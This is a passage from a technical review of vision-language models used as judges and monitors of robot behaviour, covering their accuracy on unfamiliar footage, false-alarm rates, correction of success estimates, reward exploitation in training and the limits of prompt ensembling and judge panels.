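Footage can also be unfamiliar because of what happens in it. One category of the CVRR-ES benchmark contains unusual and physically anomalous activities, such as a person floating in the air or a motorbike driving on a river. If models always answered from expectation rather than from the footage, they should do especially badly here. GPT-4o scored 78.4%, slightly above its 75.0% average for the whole benchmark, and the other three closed models tested also beat their own averages. The seven open models scored only 16% to 27%, but most of them did nearly as badly on the other categories. People scored 96.8%. These results are only modest evidence that unusual events weren't a special problem, because Khattak and colleagues used only about 20 videos per category and some categories may have easier questions.

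Newer models are even better at recognising impossible events. *Video-HOCA* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on videos that break the laws of physics, such as one in which coffee pours into a cup but the level never rises. The best, Qwen3.5-122B, correctly judged whether a video was physically plausible 88.0% of the time, compared with 74.0% for GPT-4o. However, the impossible videos came from video generators and the plausible ones were real, so a model could do well just by spotting artificial footage.

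That shortcut doesn't help when the model has to choose the correct description of what is wrong. On this task, Qwen3.5-27B scored a macro-F1 of 90.2 out of 100 for objects with impossible properties and 85.7 for impossible interactions, while GPT-4o scored 59.3 and 57.1. People were right 96% of the time.

Without a list of possible answers, models can still miss such events. In a pilot by Liu and colleagues, a model given whole videos found the anomaly in one of ten. When they had a model describe the frames one by one and then combined the descriptions, they found the anomaly in nine of the ten, along with some anomalies that weren't there. The sample was very small, and they used this only to build their dataset, but it suggests that the frames often contained the evidence and the model didn't report it when describing the whole video at once.

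### Has the model seen anything similar?

Two studies tested whether CLIP's good results on sketches and other pictures unlike ordinary photographs come from having seen similar pictures in training.

Close matches in the training data explain only a small part of CLIP's success at classifying sketches. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* found that accuracy rose with similarity, from 35% on sketches with no close match in the training data to up to 69% on those with a near duplicate. The researchers then removed 8.3 million training images that were more similar to the test sketches than any image in ImageNet, a smaller collection of mostly photographs. After retraining, CLIP's accuracy on sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. They estimated that it would have fallen to about 14% if CLIP generalised no better than models trained on ImageNet.

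*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) found that removing close matches had still left about 11 million sketches, paintings and similar pictures in the training data. The researchers trained a classifier to find such pictures, then trained CLIP on 57 million images that contained almost none of them.

| CLIP's training data (57 million images each) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on sketches, paintings and similar |
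|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by drawings and similar | 39.0% | 40.8% |

The model, the test images and the size of the training set were the same each time, so this is strong evidence that a missing style lowers accuracy. The relative loss also stayed about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images. The two studies are compatible, because CLIP needs sketches in its training data but not a near copy of the particular sketch.

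It's less clear how much this matters for judges. Both studies tested whether CLIP could name what a still image shows, and a generative model that judges video may behave differently. Video from a typical simulator may also not count as a new style. Mayilvahanan and colleagues grouped high-quality computer renderings with photographs if they kept fine textures, and grouped images with drawings if their textures were flat or simplified. By that standard, the furnished homes in ENACT are close to photographs, which could help explain why changing their rendering made so little difference.

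MountainCar is a line drawing, but even that style probably wasn't new to CLIP. At least 7.9% of the web images that Mayilvahanan and colleagues examined were drawings, paintings or similar pictures. This makes it more likely that CLIP struggled with MountainCar because the drawing contained no recognisable mountain.

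## What do misclassifications cost a monitor?

A judge with respectable test results can still raise far more false alarms than real ones when it monitors a robot that rarely fails. *OSCAR* provides realistic error rates to illustrate this. Its 100 real robot clips showed 50 successes and 50 failures. GPT-5 recognised 33 of the successes (66%) and 45 of the failures (90%).

Suppose a monitor with those error rates checks 10,000 recordings, and 2% of them show failures. It catches 180 of the 200 failures and misses 20. It also flags 34% of the 9,800 successes, which adds 3,332 false alarms, so only about 5% of its alarms point to actual failures.

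### Why rare failures make alarms unreliable

If b is the base rate of failures, c the share of failures the judge catches and a the share of successes it wrongly flags, the share of alarms that are real is

bc / (bc + (1 − b)a).

On a balanced test like OSCAR's, the base rate b is 0.5 and 73% of the alarms are real. At a base rate of 2%, only 5% of the same judge's alarms are real, although it is no worse at telling successes from failures. For half the alarms to be real at that base rate, a judge that catches 90% of failures could wrongly flag at most 1.8% of successes.

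The monitor in the example is still useful, because someone who reviews only its alarms watches 35% of the recordings and finds 90% of the failures. But 50 failures are too few to estimate its miss rate precisely. Catching 45 of 50 is compatible with a true detection rate of about 79% to 96%, so the monitor could miss from 9 to 43 of the 200 failures.

Unfamiliar footage could change both error rates. In the table below, the first row uses OSCAR's measured rates and the others are hypothetical. All rows assume 10,000 recordings with 200 failures.

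| Error rates | Failures caught | Successes flagged | Failures missed | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured on real clips | 90% | 34% | 20 | 3,332 | 5.1% |
| Hypothetical: more false alarms | 90% | 50% | 20 | 4,900 | 3.5% |
| Hypothetical: more misses | 60% | 34% | 80 | 3,332 | 3.5% |
| Hypothetical: leans towards "success" | 60% | 10% | 80 | 980 | 10.9% |

The last row is the most worrying because it would look like an improvement. Alarms fall from 3,512 to 1,100 and a larger share are real, but the monitor misses four times as many failures. An operator who reviews only alarms never sees these misses, and a random check of 100 recordings the monitor passed would find less than one missed failure on average.

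An absence of alarms is therefore weak evidence that nothing is going wrong. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a language model that checked conversations between customers and automated agents and caught roughly a fifth of the known kinds of problem. It concludes that an alarm rate near zero is almost no evidence of the true rate of problems. This is a little too strong if the monitor's catch rate is known, because a monitor that caught a fifth of all failures would be unlikely to raise no alarms in 10,000 recordings if 2% of them showed failures. On unfamiliar footage, however, the catch rate is usually unknown, and it could be zero for a new kind of failure.

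### Correcting a measured success rate

The same errors distort estimates of how often a robot succeeds. If S is the true success rate, s the share of successes the judge recognises and f the share of failures it recognises, the judge's expected pass rate is

P = sS + (1 − f)(1 − S).

With OSCAR's rates, a robot that succeeds 50% of the time gets a pass rate of 38%, with 33 points from successes and 5 from failures judged as successes. The two kinds of error cancel only when the true success rate is about 23%. Below that, the pass rate is too high. For example, a robot that succeeds 5% of the time gets a pass rate of 13%. Differences between robots also shrink. True success rates of 40% and 60% become pass rates of 32% and 44%, though the order stays the same if the judge has the same error rates for both robots.

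Solving the equation for S gives a correction that statisticians have used since 1978:

S = (P + f − 1) / (s + f − 1).

For a pass rate of 38%, this gives 0.28 / 0.56 = 50%, the correct value. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction and gives a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in s and f. OSCAR's rates come from only 50 clips of each outcome, so the interval in this example runs from about 36% to 64%, however many recordings the judge scores. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable for weak judges. The denominator is then close to zero, so small errors in s and f change the result greatly.

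The correction can also make an estimate worse if the judge's error rates were measured on different footage. Suppose that on new footage the judge still recognises 66% of successes, but the share of failures it recognises drops from 90% to 70%. For a robot that succeeds half the time, the pass rate is 48%, which happens to be nearly right, but correcting it with the old rates gives 68%. If the judge instead recognises only 50% of successes and still 90% of failures, the pass rate is 30% and the correction raises it only to 36%.

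Lee, Zeng and colleagues say that their estimate remains unbiased when the test data differ from the data used to measure the error rates. Their formula supports this if only the mix of successes and failures changes, but not if the judge makes more errors on new footage. Among text judges, error rates can vary widely between datasets. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) measured one judge's error rate at 2.3% on film data, 7.5% on Yelp data and 21.8% on Amazon data. For the films, one of the two error rates was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected results were below zero.

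Monitors are especially prone to such impossible results because failures are rare. If 98% of attempts succeed, a judge with OSCAR's rates passes 65% of them. If an earlier test had found that the judge recognizes 60% of successes, instead of the actual 66%, the corrected success rate would be 110%.

OSCAR measured the judge's errors on real clips but then used the judge on generated ones. A video generator predicted what would happen when seven robot policies acted in 65 situations, and GPT-5 scored the resulting 455 videos. On average, the success rates from the generated videos were within 1.7 percentage points of the real ones, which is surprisingly close for a judge that misses a third of successes. With the same error rates and generated videos that showed the true outcomes, the gap would be that small only if the policies' success rates were mostly near 23%. Otherwise, the judge must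 have made different errors on generated clips, or the generator's mistakes must have offset the judge's. Testing the judge on labelled generated clips would help to separate these explanations.

### Can models spot unsafe behaviour?

A robot can complete its task and still do something undesirable, such as handing someone scissors with the points towards them. *Task Success is not Enough* (Guan, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could detect such behaviour in 175 videos covering 51 household tasks. In most of the videos, a person imitated a robot using a hand-held grabber. GPT-4V, a model from 2023, identified 69% of the undesirable behaviours that people had marked, and 62% of its criticisms were valid.

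Those figures cover only videos in which something was wrong. GPT-4V flagged 93% of these bad videos, but it also flagged 94% of the videos that showed good behaviour, almost always for events that hadn't happened. Its balanced accuracy for whole videos was therefore 0.50, no better than chance. Gemini 1.0 Pro had the opposite bias, passing 72% of the good videos but flagging only 43% of the bad ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.57.

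The researchers then told GPT-4V which of the events in its criticisms had not occurred. With this feedback, 98% of its criticisms were valid and it passed 98% of the good videos, while the share of undesirable behaviours it identified fell slightly, to 63%. People supplied the feedback, so an automatic monitor couldn't achieve this result, but it shows that most of the invalid criticisms came from misperceiving the video. In a related test, GPT-4 read people's descriptions of the videos instead of watching them, and located and explained the undesirable behaviour in 110 of 114 cases. The descriptions had already picked out the important events, which made the task much easier.

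Newer models still struggle to warn of danger at the right time. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 438 simulated or generated videos of household hazards, most involving robots. The models checked each video in overlapping two-second windows and had to identify when a hazard began. GPT-5.1 gave no warning before the harm occurred in 29% of the videos, and Claude Opus 4.1 in 10%. However, Claude warned too soon, before any visible movement towards danger, in 67% of the videos, and GPT-5.1 in 38%. They warned during the best period for stopping the robot in only 15% and 14% of the videos, respectively.

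Every video contained a hazard, so the test can't show how often the models would raise an alarm on a completely safe recording. The premature warnings suggest they would do so often. Both models date from 2025, and current ones may do better.

A model can also have high accuracy while missing almost every unsafe moment. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models with seven to eight billion parameters on 34,912 moments from recordings of moving robots. The models had to label each moment safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. The best accuracy was 73%, but always answering "safe" would have scored 72%. Only 4% of the moments were unsafe, and no model recognised more than about 1% of those in any of the 96 set-ups tested.

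Some of those misses may come from different definitions of "unsafe". The researchers mostly labelled a moment unsafe when a person or obstacle was closer than a set distance, between 35 and 60 centimetres depending on the robot. They didn't give the models these distances, and a model that saw the danger might have called it "potentially unsafe" instead. In the two set-ups with the widest coverage, a model gave that lesser warning before 84 of the 86 unsafe events. Most of these warnings came too early to count as useful, though, and the analysis doesn't show how many other warnings were not followed by an unsafe event.

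### Why harmful events may look unfamiliar

Events that are rare in the world are probably also rare in a model's training data. Harmful events can also change how a recording looks. A collision may shake the camera and blur the picture, or an object may fall where the camera can't see it. A judge tested on common failures, such as a gripper closing on empty air, may therefore be less accurate on dangerous events than it was in the test.

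This isn't always the case. A fire may be easier to notice than a slightly misplaced peg, and capable models did reasonably well on the unusual and impossible events described earlier. But the possibility is a reason to measure accuracy on harmful events separately. Suppose a judge catches 90% of 180 ordinary failures but only 40% of 20 harmful ones. Its overall catch rate is 85%, even though it misses 12 of the 20 failures that matter most. A test with 50 failures in the same proportions would contain only five harmful ones, too few for a reliable estimate.

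### Training a robot against the judge

When a judge's verdicts are the reward in reinforcement learning, the judge's errors affect what the robot learns to do. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot on a nut-assembly task, with a vision-language model's verdicts as the only reward. The reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. The judge often marked attempts as successful too soon, so the robot could earn rewards without finishing.

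False passes are especially harmful early in training, when successes are rare. In another task in the same paper, moving a can, the judge passed every successful clip but also 26% of clips in which the task was unfinished. If a robot early in training succeeded once in 100 attempts and the judge made errors at the same rates, the robot would receive about 26 false rewards for each real one.

The researchers revised the judge's instructions, giving a hundred times more weight to rejecting failures than to recognising successes. False passes fell to zero on the three demonstrations they used, but the judge now recognised only 69% of successes. Its balanced accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.84, yet robots trained with the revised judge learned much better. The judge with the higher balanced accuracy can therefore be the worse one to use as a reward.

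Training can also increase real successes and false passes together, which makes the problem harder to notice. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer scores as the reward. Success rose from 17% to 27% of attempts, but the robot also opened the wrong drawer in 25% of attempts, up from 14%. When the reward came from the simulator's own record of the task, success rose by a similar amount and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed.

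The researchers explain this with a standard formula for reinforcement learning that penalises the robot for departing from its original behaviour. If an attempt x originally has probability p₀(x) and receives the score r(x), the ideal result of training gives it a probability proportional to

p₀(x) · e^(r(x)/β).

A larger β means a stronger penalty and less change. When the change is small, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is higher than the average for all attempts. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts, so training made both successes and wrong-drawer failures more common at the expense of other failures. Wrong-drawer failures increased despite scoring lower than successes because they outscored the many attempts in which the robot achieved little.

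In a rough calculation where every attempt receives the average score for its outcome and β is 0.5, this effect raises successes from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, which is close to what happened.

Robometer's overall AUROC on the original robot's attempts reached 0.85 because most failures were easy to recognise. Its AUROC for separating successes from wrong-drawer failures was only 0.54, barely above chance. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 17% of all failures before training to 34% afterwards, so the overall AUROC from before training was no longer a good guide to Robometer's reliability.

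The wrong drawer doesn't look strange, but Robometer misjudged it because its scores depended too little on which drawer the instruction named. The formula also applies to any other footage that scores too high, including footage of a robot in an odd position or an arm hiding the object. Training makes such footage more common, whether or not anyone included it when testing the judge.

Luo and colleagues supported their explanation by changing the reward. Before scoring each attempt, they re-rendered its frames with every object the instruction didn't name in its original place. The robot could then no longer earn reward by opening the wrong drawer, and wrong-drawer failures barely increased. The original problem also carried over to a real robot arm, which opened the wrong drawer in 24% of trials after training in simulation with Robometer, compared with 10% after training with the simulator's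 record. In each of nine studies, comparing average scores before training correctly predicted whether wrong-object failures would increase more than under an accurate reward.

### Which error costs more?

Whether a monitor is worth using depends on how much a missed failure costs compared with a review. In the example with 10,000 recordings, the monitor sends 3,512 to people for review and catches 180 failures. If people always judge correctly, using the monitor is better than reviewing nothing when a missed failure costs more than about 20 reviews. Catching the other 20 failures would take another 6,488 reviews, so if a missed failure costs more than about 324 reviews, it's cheaper to have people watch everything.

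When the judge gives probabilities, the operator can choose a threshold by weighing missed failures against extra reviews. If missing a failure is as bad as doing 100 reviews, a recording is worth reviewing whenever its chance of showing a failure is above 1%. This works only if the probabilities are accurate, and RoboJev's were much less accurate on unfamiliar robots and laboratories.

When a judge's scores are used as a reward, false passes usually do more harm than missed successes because training can make the mistaken behaviour more common. Missing some successes mainly slows learning, though a robot learns nothing from a judge that rejects everything. Lee and colleagues, who developed RoboReward, found both errors in Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model designed for robotics. It gave 2 out of 5 to a robot that had opened a drawer as instructed, and 5 out of 5 to one that was still holding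 a toy monkey above the towel where it was meant to go.

When a monitor filters training data, a false pass adds a bad example and a false alarm discards a good one. The number of each depends on how often the robot succeeds. With OSCAR's error rates, a filter applied to 10,000 attempts by a robot that succeeds 98% of the time keeps 6,468 successes and 20 failures. If the robot succeeds 20% of the time, the same filter keeps 1,320 successes and 800 failures, so 38% of the attempts it keeps are failures.

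A stricter threshold reduces this contamination but discards more good examples. Guo and colleagues set theirs at 0.8 because their judge passed too many failures when it answered only yes or no. If the discarded successes mostly come from one robot or camera position, the remaining data will underrepresent it. If developers repeatedly train a robot on the attempts that pass and then filter its new attempts, the filter acts like a reward. Any failure that reliably passes can then become more common with each round.

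## Does asking the question in several wordings help?

Asking a judge the same question in several wordings and combining the answers, called prompt ensembling, usually helps a little. On unfamiliar images, it typically raises accuracy by a percentage point or two, and it limits the effect of one badly worded question. But rewording can't restore a detail that the image encoder has lost. And when most wordings lead to the wrong verdict on a recording, a vote among them is more likely to give that verdict than a single wording chosen at random.

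### Combining sentences or answers

CLIP's developers introduced prompt ensembling for contrastive models in 2021. They used 80 templates, which produce sentences such as "a photo of a large dog" and "a photo of a little dog", and averaged the vectors of all the sentences for each label. Döbler, Marsden and colleagues (2024), in *A Lost Opportunity for Vision-Language Models*, write the average of J text vectors as

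t̄ = (1/J)(t₁ + t₂ + … + t_J).

For a judge, the sentences might be "the cup is on the shelf", "a cup standing on a shelf" and "the robot has put the cup on the shelf". The judge compares the frame's vector v with t̄ instead of with the vector of a single sentence. The resulting score, v · t̄, is the average of the single-sentence scores v · t₁, v · t₂ and so on. Rescaling t̄ to length 1 multiplies every clip's score by the same factor, so it doesn't change the clips' ranking. The method adds almost no computation, because the program can compute t̄ once and reuse it for every frame.

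A generative model has no single text vector to average, so the operator combines its answers. *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021), a survey of prompting methods, describes averaging the probabilities from different prompts as the most intuitive approach. Another approach is a majority vote, which can give a different result. If three wordings give success probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.95, the vote is two to one for failure, but the average is 0.62, which favours success. Averaging takes into account how high or low each probability is, which helps only if the probabilities reflect how likely success is.

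### What no wording can recover

Suppose a peg is in its hole in one clip and just beside it in another, and the encoder turns the clips into vectors v₁ and v₂. For a sentence with vector t, the gap between their scores is

v₁ · t − v₂ · t = (v₁ − v₂) · t.

If the encoder maps both clips to the same vector, v₁ − v₂ is zero, so the gap between their scores is zero for every sentence. Averaging the vectors of several sentences gives another vector t, so it can't separate the clips either. If the clip vectors are 0.01 apart, no sentence vector of length 1 can separate their scores by more than 0.01.

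Rewording can help when the two vectors differ but the sentence produces little or no gap between their scores. For example, in two dimensions, let v₁ − v₂ = (0, 0.3). A sentence with vector (1, 0) gives a gap of 0, while one with vector (0.6, 0.8) gives a gap of 0.24. Averaging the two sentences gives a gap of 0.12, before any rescaling. This is better than using the first sentence alone but worse than using the second, so averaging is most useful when nobody knows which wording is good.

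Generative models have a similar limit. In the common design, the encoder processes the frames without seeing the question, so if two clips produce identical visual tokens, the language model can't tell them apart, however the question is worded. But the language model may ignore a detail that the tokens contain, and then a different prompt might get the model to use it. For example, asking Claude Sonnet 4.6 for a structured verdict on the grid worlds more than doubled its score on the same images.

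Gu, Beirami and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Prompts on Vision-Language Models*, provide good evidence that a model can fail to use details its encoder has captured. They froze the encoder and language model of an early generative model and trained only the prompt, which consisted of vectors rather than ordinary words, on five labelled photographs per class. With eight classes to choose from, the model classified 71.3% of sketches correctly using the trained prompt, compared with 48.8% when its prompt contained similar labelled photographs as examples. Since the encoder hadn't changed, its output for the sketches must have contained information that the model didn't use when given the example photographs.

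This is a generous estimate of what rewording can do, because trained vectors can express things that no sentence would. The trained prompts also did worse than examples on classes that weren't among the labelled photographs. Changing the visual input helped further. Accuracy on sketches rose to 84.6% when the researchers gave the model each image at three sizes and trained the prompt to match.

### Small gains on unfamiliar images

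Döbler and colleagues tested CLIP on 17 collections of images, comparing the single template "a photo of a ..." with an average over many templates. These are some of the error rates for the smaller of their two main models:

| Images | Error with one wording | Error with averaged wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 33.3% | 31.7% |
| Sketches of the same classes | 53.9% | 51.7% |
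| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 26.0% | 22.5% |
| Photographs with added blur, noise and similar | 75.5% | 73.8% |
| Satellite images | 58.5% | 51.8% |
| Human actions | 34.9% | 32.6% |
| Flowers | 32.6% | 34.2% |
| Average of all 17 collections | 39.7% | 38.1% |

The larger model's average error fell by a similar amount, from 30.8% to 29.1%. But averaging over wordings did little to reduce the extra error caused by unfamiliar images. The smaller model's error was 20.6 points higher on sketches than on photographs with one wording, and 20.0 points higher with averaged wordings. Most of the improvement on sketches therefore occurred on photographs too.

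Other tests found similar gains. In *A Sentence Speaks a Thousand Images* (2023), which used CLIP's text vectors to train another image classifier, 80 templates improved accuracy on unfamiliar image styles by 0.5 points. *Fair Context Learning for Evidence-Balanced Test-Time Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2026) added a vote over seven templates to its method for adapting CLIP and gained about 1.5 to 2 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

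A single well-chosen wording can beat the average of several. When Döbler and colleagues used the template "a blurry satellite photo of", the error on satellite images fell to 46.3%, compared with 51.8% for averaged wordings. An operator who knows what is unusual about the footage might therefore do better by describing it in the prompt, such as "a crude computer drawing of a robot", although these results come from classifying still images.

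Varying the image sometimes helped much more than varying the wording. On photographs that were especially hard for earlier classifiers, averaging over the wordings lowered the error from 52.3% to 49.9%. Also averaging over altered copies of each image lowered it to 37.3%. On the blurred and noisy photographs, though, the altered copies slightly increased the error.

Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, searched automatically for combinations of words that improved CLIP's classifications, then combined several of these prompts. For one CLIP model, accuracy on ordinary photographs rose from 66.9% to 69.5%, but accuracy on sketches stayed at 48.4% or 48.5% and accuracy on renditions fell from 77.8% to 76.8%. They conclude that CLIP's accuracy depends mainly on how it represents the image, and that improving the prompt has limited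 impact. Their results support this for one way of finding prompts, but the search may have missed a better wording for sketches.

### The cost of one bad wording

The strongest practical reason to use several wordings is that a single one can produce much less accurate answers. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked models to name simple coloured shapes. LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, got 86.4% right with a prompt written for the task and 49.0% with a general instruction to classify the image. They base their warning that a poor prompt can lower accuracy by 37% on this result, though the drop is more exactly 37 percentage points.

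GPT-4o scored 92.8% on the same shapes with all three prompts. Wording did affect its accuracy at telling whether a face was male or female, which ranged from 82.9% to 93.8%. But wording hardly mattered on difficult real images. GPT-4o's accuracy ranged only from 51.2% to 51.8% at identifying animals in wildlife camera photographs, and stayed at about 25% on satellite images. Averaging three prompts that all fail on the same images would not have helped.

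Newer text models show a similar pattern. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models as judges of written reports and records of programming work, and found that the weaker models were more sensitive to the prompt. Prompt ensembling may therefore become less useful as protection against bad wording as judges improve, but confirming this would require tests of current models on video.

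### Why five answers aren't five votes

Combining answers works by cancelling errors, and errors that occur together don't cancel. Suppose K wordings each produce a score whose random error has variance σ², and the errors of any two wordings have correlation r. The variance of the average score is

σ² × (r + (1 − r)/K).

If the wordings' errors are uncorrelated (r = 0), averaging five wordings cuts the variance to a fifth. If r is 0.4, it cuts the variance only to 0.52 of its original value, and no number of wordings can bring it below 0.4 of the original. Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that all the wordings share. If every wording makes unfamiliar failures score 0.2 too high, their average will also be 0.2 too high.

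For yes-or-no verdicts, voting across wordings can reduce accuracy. Suppose 70% of clips are easy and 30% are hard, and each wording is right with probability 0.9 on easy clips and 0.3 on hard ones. On any given clip, the votes are independent.

| Number of votes | Accuracy on easy clips | Accuracy on hard clips | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.300 | 0.720 |
| 3 | 0.972 | 0.216 | 0.745 |
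| 5 | 0.991 | 0.163 | 0.743 |
| 7 | 0.997 | 0.126 | 0.736 |
| Unlimited | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.700 |

Five votes raise overall accuracy by about two points but nearly halve accuracy on the hard clips. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) explains that repetition favours whichever answer is already more likely, so the majority tends towards the right verdict when each answer has more than an even chance of being right, and towards the wrong one when it has less.

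The overall figure rises and then falls because the gains run out before the losses do. If p is the chance that one answer is right, going from 2n − 1 votes to 2n + 1 changes the accuracy on a clip by

C(2n − 1, n) × (p(1 − p))ⁿ × (2p − 1),

where C(2n − 1, n) is the number of ways to choose n answers from 2n − 1. The term p(1 − p) is 0.09 for the easy clips and 0.21 for the hard ones, so its powers shrink much faster for the easy clips. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) also shows that a mixture of easy and hard questions can make voting accuracy rise and then fall.

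This is a particular problem when the footage is new. On familiar recordings where only 10% of the clips are hard, five votes would raise accuracy from 0.84 to 0.91. On unfamiliar recordings where half the clips are hard, they would lower it from 0.60 to 0.58. Someone who tested the ensemble only on familiar recordings would see a clear improvement and no sign of the later drop. In this example, five votes lower accuracy once more than about 40% of the clips are hard.

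The example also shows how correlation can arise between votes that are independent on each clip. They tend to be wrong on the same clips, because some clips are hard for every wording. To measure this, one can put two wordings to the judge on a set of labelled clips. If P₁ is the average accuracy of one answer and P₂ is the share of clips on which both answers are right, then

r = (P₂ − P₁²) / (P₁(1 − P₁)).

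Here P₁ is 0.72 and P₂ is 0.594, so r is 0.375. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) uses two labelled answers per example in this way to bound the gain from further voting. A high correlation usually leaves little room for improvement.

Majority voting can raise a model's average accuracy while lowering its accuracy on most problems. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested voting with small text models on 198 hard science problems. Voting raised a Qwen model's overall accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% but lowered its accuracy on 56.6% of the problems. A Llama model's overall accuracy rose from 27.3% to 31.3%, but its accuracy fell on 65.7% of the problems. The averages rose because a few large gains outweighed the many losses. Both models were usually wrong even before voting, so a competent video judge should have fewer such losses on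 ordinary footage, but it could have just as many on a collection of videos that it usually misjudges.

### Pooling different judges

If a model makes the same errors across several wordings of a question, a natural alternative is to ask several models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how independent the models in such a panel are. Nine text models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct.

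The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The number of independent votes that would reduce the variance as much as K correlated ones is

K / (1 + (K − 1)r),

which is 2.18 for the nine models. With the same correlation, even an unlimited panel would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes. The majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and a predicted 94% if the models had made their errors independently. On a second collection of sentences, the panel scored 77.7% and its best member 84.2%.

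Some of the shared errors may be disputes over the labels, since Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed. There is less room for opinion about a recording of a dropped cup. But the models also share other sources of error, such as similar training data, and a video panel would probably have these too.

In *Is Your Video Language Model a Reliable Judge?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) tried pooling judges that watch video. The judges used a scale from 1 to 5 to rate other models' answers to questions about videos. Four weaker models, including Video-LLaVA and GPT-4o mini, wrote reviews, and GPT-4o gave a final rating after seeing the video, the answer and the reviews. Liu and Zhang compared the ratings with those from a debate between text models that had the correct answers. They measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and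 1 for perfect agreement.

GPT-4o agreed with the reference better when it worked alone than when it saw the other judges' reviews. Its kappa reached 0.60 alone, on questions about social context, while the highest average for any category with the reviews was 0.43. Using only the judges that had done well in each category still gave worse results overall than GPT-4o's own ratings. Video-LLaVA gave nearly every answer about 4 out of 5, so its reviews contained almost no information about which answers were right.

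GPT-4o read the other opinions and could be swayed by them, which would not happen in a vote. A vote that gave the weak judges little weight might have done less damage. The reference may also have favoured GPT-4o, since a text-only version of it took part in the debate. The result is still a good reason not to assume that adding judges is harmless.

Combining judges may not help much, even when they have opposite weaknesses. In *VISOR*, Saurabh, Valle and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash judge 1,032 videos of simulated robot arms, half of which showed successes. GPT-4.1 rarely accepted a failure as a success but missed many successes. Gemini recognised more successes on three of the four tasks but accepted many more failures. The researchers suggest combining the two models, for example by voting.

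The paper didn't test combining two judges, but its figures allow a rough estimate. The operator could pass a video if both judges pass it, or if either does. On the task of moving one object near another, GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy works out at about 0.60 and Gemini's at 0.58. If their errors were independent, requiring both to pass a video would give 0.58, and requiring only one would give 0.60. On the other three tasks, both rules would do worse than GPT-4.1 alone. Combining the models' probabilities could do better, but only if those probabilities reflected how likely each verdict was to be right.

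### Does disagreement reveal unfamiliar footage?

Even if voting doesn't improve the verdicts, disagreement between wordings could show which clips a person should check. In the example with easy and hard clips, five wordings disagree on 83% of the hard clips and 41% of the easy ones. Sending every clip with a split verdict to a reviewer would catch about 80% of the majority vote's errors, but the reviewer would have to watch 54% of the clips.

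Disagreement between wordings can also mislead, because it is low both when the judge is consistently right and when it is consistently wrong. If each answer to a yes-or-no question has probability p of being right, two independent answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p). This is highest when p is 0.5, and is 0.18 whether p is 0.9 or 0.1. If each wording were right on hard clips only 5% of the time, instead of 30%, the five wordings would disagree on just 23% of them. The unfamiliar footage would then produce less disagreement than the familiar footage.

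The VISOR results suggest that consistent errors are common. Each model judged every video ten times with the same prompt and with randomness set as low as possible, so stable verdicts were expected. But the models were also extremely confident. Gemini gave its chosen verdict an average probability of at least 99.99% on every task, while its reported results imply that it was right only 58% to 73% of the time. Saurabh and colleagues also checked whether the models were less certain when they made larger errors. The correlations ranged from about −0.02 to 0.31, too weak for uncertainty to be a reliable sign of a wrong verdict.

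*Video VLMs as Judges on Waymo's E2E Driving Set* (2026), a personal blog post, measured how much three small open models' answers varied with the wording of a question. The test was small, using 50 eight-second clips from Waymo, a self-driving car company. Each clip combined the views from eight cameras in one picture. The models had to choose which of ten categories, such as "cyclist" or "construction", described the scene, and they answered eight wordings of this question.

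The test used entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probabilities over the possible answers. It is 0 bits when the model is certain and 3.32 bits when it considers all ten categories equally likely. If p₁ to p_K are the probabilities from K wordings and p̄ is their average, the disagreement between the wordings is

H(p̄) − (1/K)(H(p₁) + … + H(p_K)),

where H is the entropy. For a simpler yes-or-no question, suppose half the wordings are certain of "yes" and half are certain of "no". The disagreement is then 1 bit. If every wording gives 50% to each answer, the average is the same but the disagreement is 0, because the wordings all express the same doubt.

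| Model | Accuracy, one wording | Accuracy, most common answer from eight | Total entropy (bits) | Disagreement between wordings (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason 2-2B | 20% | 22% | 2.15 | 0.09 |
| Video-LLaVA-7B | 10% | 10% | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Molmo2-8B | 14% | 12% | 1.59 | 0.14 |

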